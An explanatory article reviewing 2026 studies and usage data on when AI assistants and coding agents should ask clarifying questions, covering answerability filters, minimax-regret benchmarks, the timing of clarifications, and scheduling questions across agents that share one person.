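MAPLE is also designed to avoid questions that people can't answer. In a route-planning task, the simulated person could answer about 64% of randomly drawn comparisons but only 43% of those whose answers were hardest for the learner to predict. Mahmud and colleagues had a language model go down the list of uncertain comparisons and pick the first one it judged answerable, based on the person's remarks about earlier questions. The model correctly classified 72% of the answerable comparisons and 62% of the unanswerable ones. At those rates, out of 100 comparisons on the list, it would accept about 31 of the 43 answerable ones and 22 of the other 57, so about 59% of its picks should be answerable. In the experiment, 58% were.

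That is still below the rate for random comparisons. But the learner with the filter predicted preferences better than the one without it, clearly so in the routing task and slightly in the household task. That test did not include a random learner, and all the answers came from simulated people.

### Whether a coding assistant needs to ask

OPEN and MAPLE ask at every turn until the time or the budget runs out. A coding assistant given an incomplete task description could instead act on its best guess. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarizes *Ask or Assume?*, a study that compared selective asking with never asking. The selective system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of its coding tasks. An agent that never asked solved 54.8%, and one given the full description solved 70.4%.

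The selective system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three per task. On the remaining tasks, it solved 76.9% and the agent that never asked solved 77.6%. It follows that the agent that never asked solved only about 44% of the tasks where the selective system asked questions, compared with 66% for the selective system. The selective system was therefore good at recognizing which tasks needed a question.

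If asking on the remaining tasks would have gained nothing, then by a rough calculation an agent that asked on a random 68.8% of tasks would have kept 68.8% of the improvement, or about 10 percentage points instead of 14.6.

A version using Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions per task. It solved 68.5% of the tasks on which it asked, only slightly more than the Claude version, although the two versions asked on different sets of tasks.

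### Facts that would change the plan

It is easier to recognize that something is missing than to work out which missing fact matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an assistant could lose by not asking about a particular fact. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as staffing and vehicle routing. The assistant receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a program, knows several more facts but gives them only in answer to questions about specific objects, so a general question such as "any other constraints?" yields none of them.

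The loss of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a limit of 1. Tang and colleagues then apply minimax regret to each hidden fact:

Regret(fact) = min over plans of max[loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true]

In one task, two vehicles have to collect passengers over the shortest total distance. The records give vehicle 1 a return deadline of 11:40, but the operator knows that the deadline is 10:00. If the assistant doesn't ask, its safest choice is a plan that gets the vehicle back by 10:00. That plan would be 35.3% longer than necessary if the earlier deadline didn't apply, so the regret is 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. This deadline sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call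 such a fact a twin.

The regret also depends on what else the assistant knows. Once it has learned all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from zero to 0.141.

A question may not be worth asking even if its answer would change the result. In a candy-blending task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. If the assistant already knows the other facts, asking about this price would not improve its decision.

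Tang and colleagues tested four language models. They scored the first plan each model submitted and compared it with the plan the same model made when it had every fact from the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss with every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
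| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

First plans that nobody could carry out accounted for 58% to 98% of the total loss. The models mostly planned well when they had every fact, so their main weakness was finding out what they needed to know.

The study did not test assistants that never ask, ask at random or ask about everything. The twins partly make up for the missing random baseline, because an assistant that asked about randomly chosen objects should learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate. The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts at a rate only 5 to 11 percentage points higher than twins. On 17 of the larger tasks they showed no preference for relevant facts, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing questions by regret but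 have not yet tested an assistant that does so.

The operator in these tests was a program calibrated on 79 sessions with 19 people. When an assistant proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies. An uncalibrated language model playing the operator omitted that fact in only 7%. Simulated users can therefore make it too easy for an assistant to recover after failing to ask a question.

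Letting a model revise its plan can also hide poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. It learned that something was wrong only from the rejections. In real delivery or hospital scheduling, the first plan might already be in use by then.

### How the value of an answer falls with time

An assistant may notice only partway through a task that its instructions are incomplete. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer still helps at that point. They used 84 task descriptions with something missing and prevented the assistant from asking about it. Instead, a simulated user volunteered the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the assistant usually took with full instructions. In two control conditions, the assistant either never received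 the detail or had it from the start.

The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A goal is what the user wants delivered, an input is where the data are, and a constraint is a rule the result must follow.

| Tasks and missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
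| Tool use, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the tool-use tasks, clarifying a missing goal helped only if it happened almost immediately. One user wanted data for a spreadsheet but didn't name a file format, and all three models chose JSON. When the user specified CSV halfway through, two of them had to throw away three to five steps. The value of clarifying a missing input declined more gradually, partly because an assistant can often find the right table by exploring the database.

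In Gulati and colleagues' code repair results, details that arrived after 90% of the steps still raised success well above the level without them. This contradicts their conclusion that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. In the tool-use rows of the table, only the late input did noticeably worse than no answer. Each figure is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, which may also explain why some early answers appear to work better than full instructions.

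This experiment measures the value of an answer separately from the assistant's ability to ask for it. It compares answers given at different times against no answer and against full information, but does not test selective or random asking.

In a further 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, the assistants could ask questions themselves and were told that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues consider this too late for questions about goals. That judgement relies mainly on the tool-use results, because supplying a missing goal earlier or later made no reliable difference in the office tasks, where even fully informed assistants usually failed. The models are also about a year old.

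### Several agents and one person

Even a well-timed question can delay other agents that need the same person. In the shared-supervisor model of Wang and colleagues, each agent can search existing records, do other work or submit a question. The person is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time.

Repeated failures make another search less promising. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the probability that a search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

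q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 after one failure and 0.04 after four.

Suppose an agent has submitted its question and has no other work to do. While the person is unavailable, it should search again if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, and w is the cost of each period of delay. Since 1/a is the expected wait for the person, the left side is what another search can be expected to save. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the left side falls from 0.90 before any failures to 0.13 after four and 0.07 after five, so the agent stops after its fifth failed search.

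Before asking, the agent also has to consider the penalty for interrupting the person. In the same example, it should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

In one of the paper's examples, whether an agent should search or ask first depends on whether it has other work to do. The person is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately if the person is available, and work while they answer. If the person is unavailable, it should search. The person then has to answer 75% of the time, but the agent does better overall than if it had searched first, so asking few questions is not always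 a sign of a good assistant.

The best question to answer first also depends on what other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task is certain to need the person, they should answer B first and let A's agent search, because if the search succeeds, the person is free for the third task. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task separately cannot always identify the best question to answer first.

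Calculating the best decision for a large group of tasks takes too long, so they use an estimate:

Estimated cost = Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i if it doesn't have to share the person, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of two tasks that do share the person. The difference in brackets is the extra cost of sharing. For example, if two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. Sharing then adds a cost of 2. At each step, the rule picks the actions with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

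In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this rule cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| With the price of sharing | 0.07% |
| Without the price of sharing | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
| Always ask, tasks in random order | 58.8% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% |

Always asking cost 6.3% more than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60.1% more when they were available a quarter of the time. With a few tasks, most of the saving comes from comparing the costs of searching and asking, and little from using the price of sharing. That price matters more in larger groups of tasks, and using it reduced costs by 12.1% with 48 tasks.

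Under the random rule, agents ask about every task and only the order varies, so it doesn't test whether to ask. The comparison didn't include a rule of never asking, because agents in this model cannot guess a missing requirement. The targeted rule needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available, and errors in these estimates raised its cost by up to about 10% in individual cases.

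Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Sol agents choosing suppliers, four tasks at a time. When the person was available a quarter of the time and search costs were low, the average cost was 31.5 with their rule and 42.1 with always asking. When the person was always available and search costs were high, both averaged 13.4. There were only ten groups of tasks per setting, and costs varied widely. The agents made no mistakes, but a script supplied the person's answers and an outside rule decided when the agents should ask, so the test covered coordinating questions but not noticing when one was needed.

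### What usage data can show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic's account of Anthropic's findings.

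Many of the assistant's stops had little to do with unclear preferences. In Anthropic's analysis, which used Claude to classify the reasons, the assistant stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%.

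These data show how often and when an agent asks questions, but not whether the questions were useful. A higher rate on complex tasks could mean that the agent recognizes when it is uncertain, or that it asks more needless questions when a task looks hard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features may affect the rate. A user who picks one of two proposed approaches might have got the same result from an agent that went ahead without asking. A developer could test this by suppressing a random share of the questions on low-risk tasks, having the agent act on its best guess, and comparing the results with those from tasks where it asked.

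Usage data also cannot show which questions an agent should have asked but didn't. When people interrupted Claude Code, they did so 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code may have failed to ask a question before some of these interruptions, while others may have corrected ordinary mistakes.

A count of questions also leaves out the time spent waiting for answers. In July 2026 Thariq, who maintains Claude Code's question tool at Anthropic, wrote that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Thariq changed the tool in response, but the change also drew complaints and is now optional. Thariq acknowledged that some users had come to treat the questions as a safety check.
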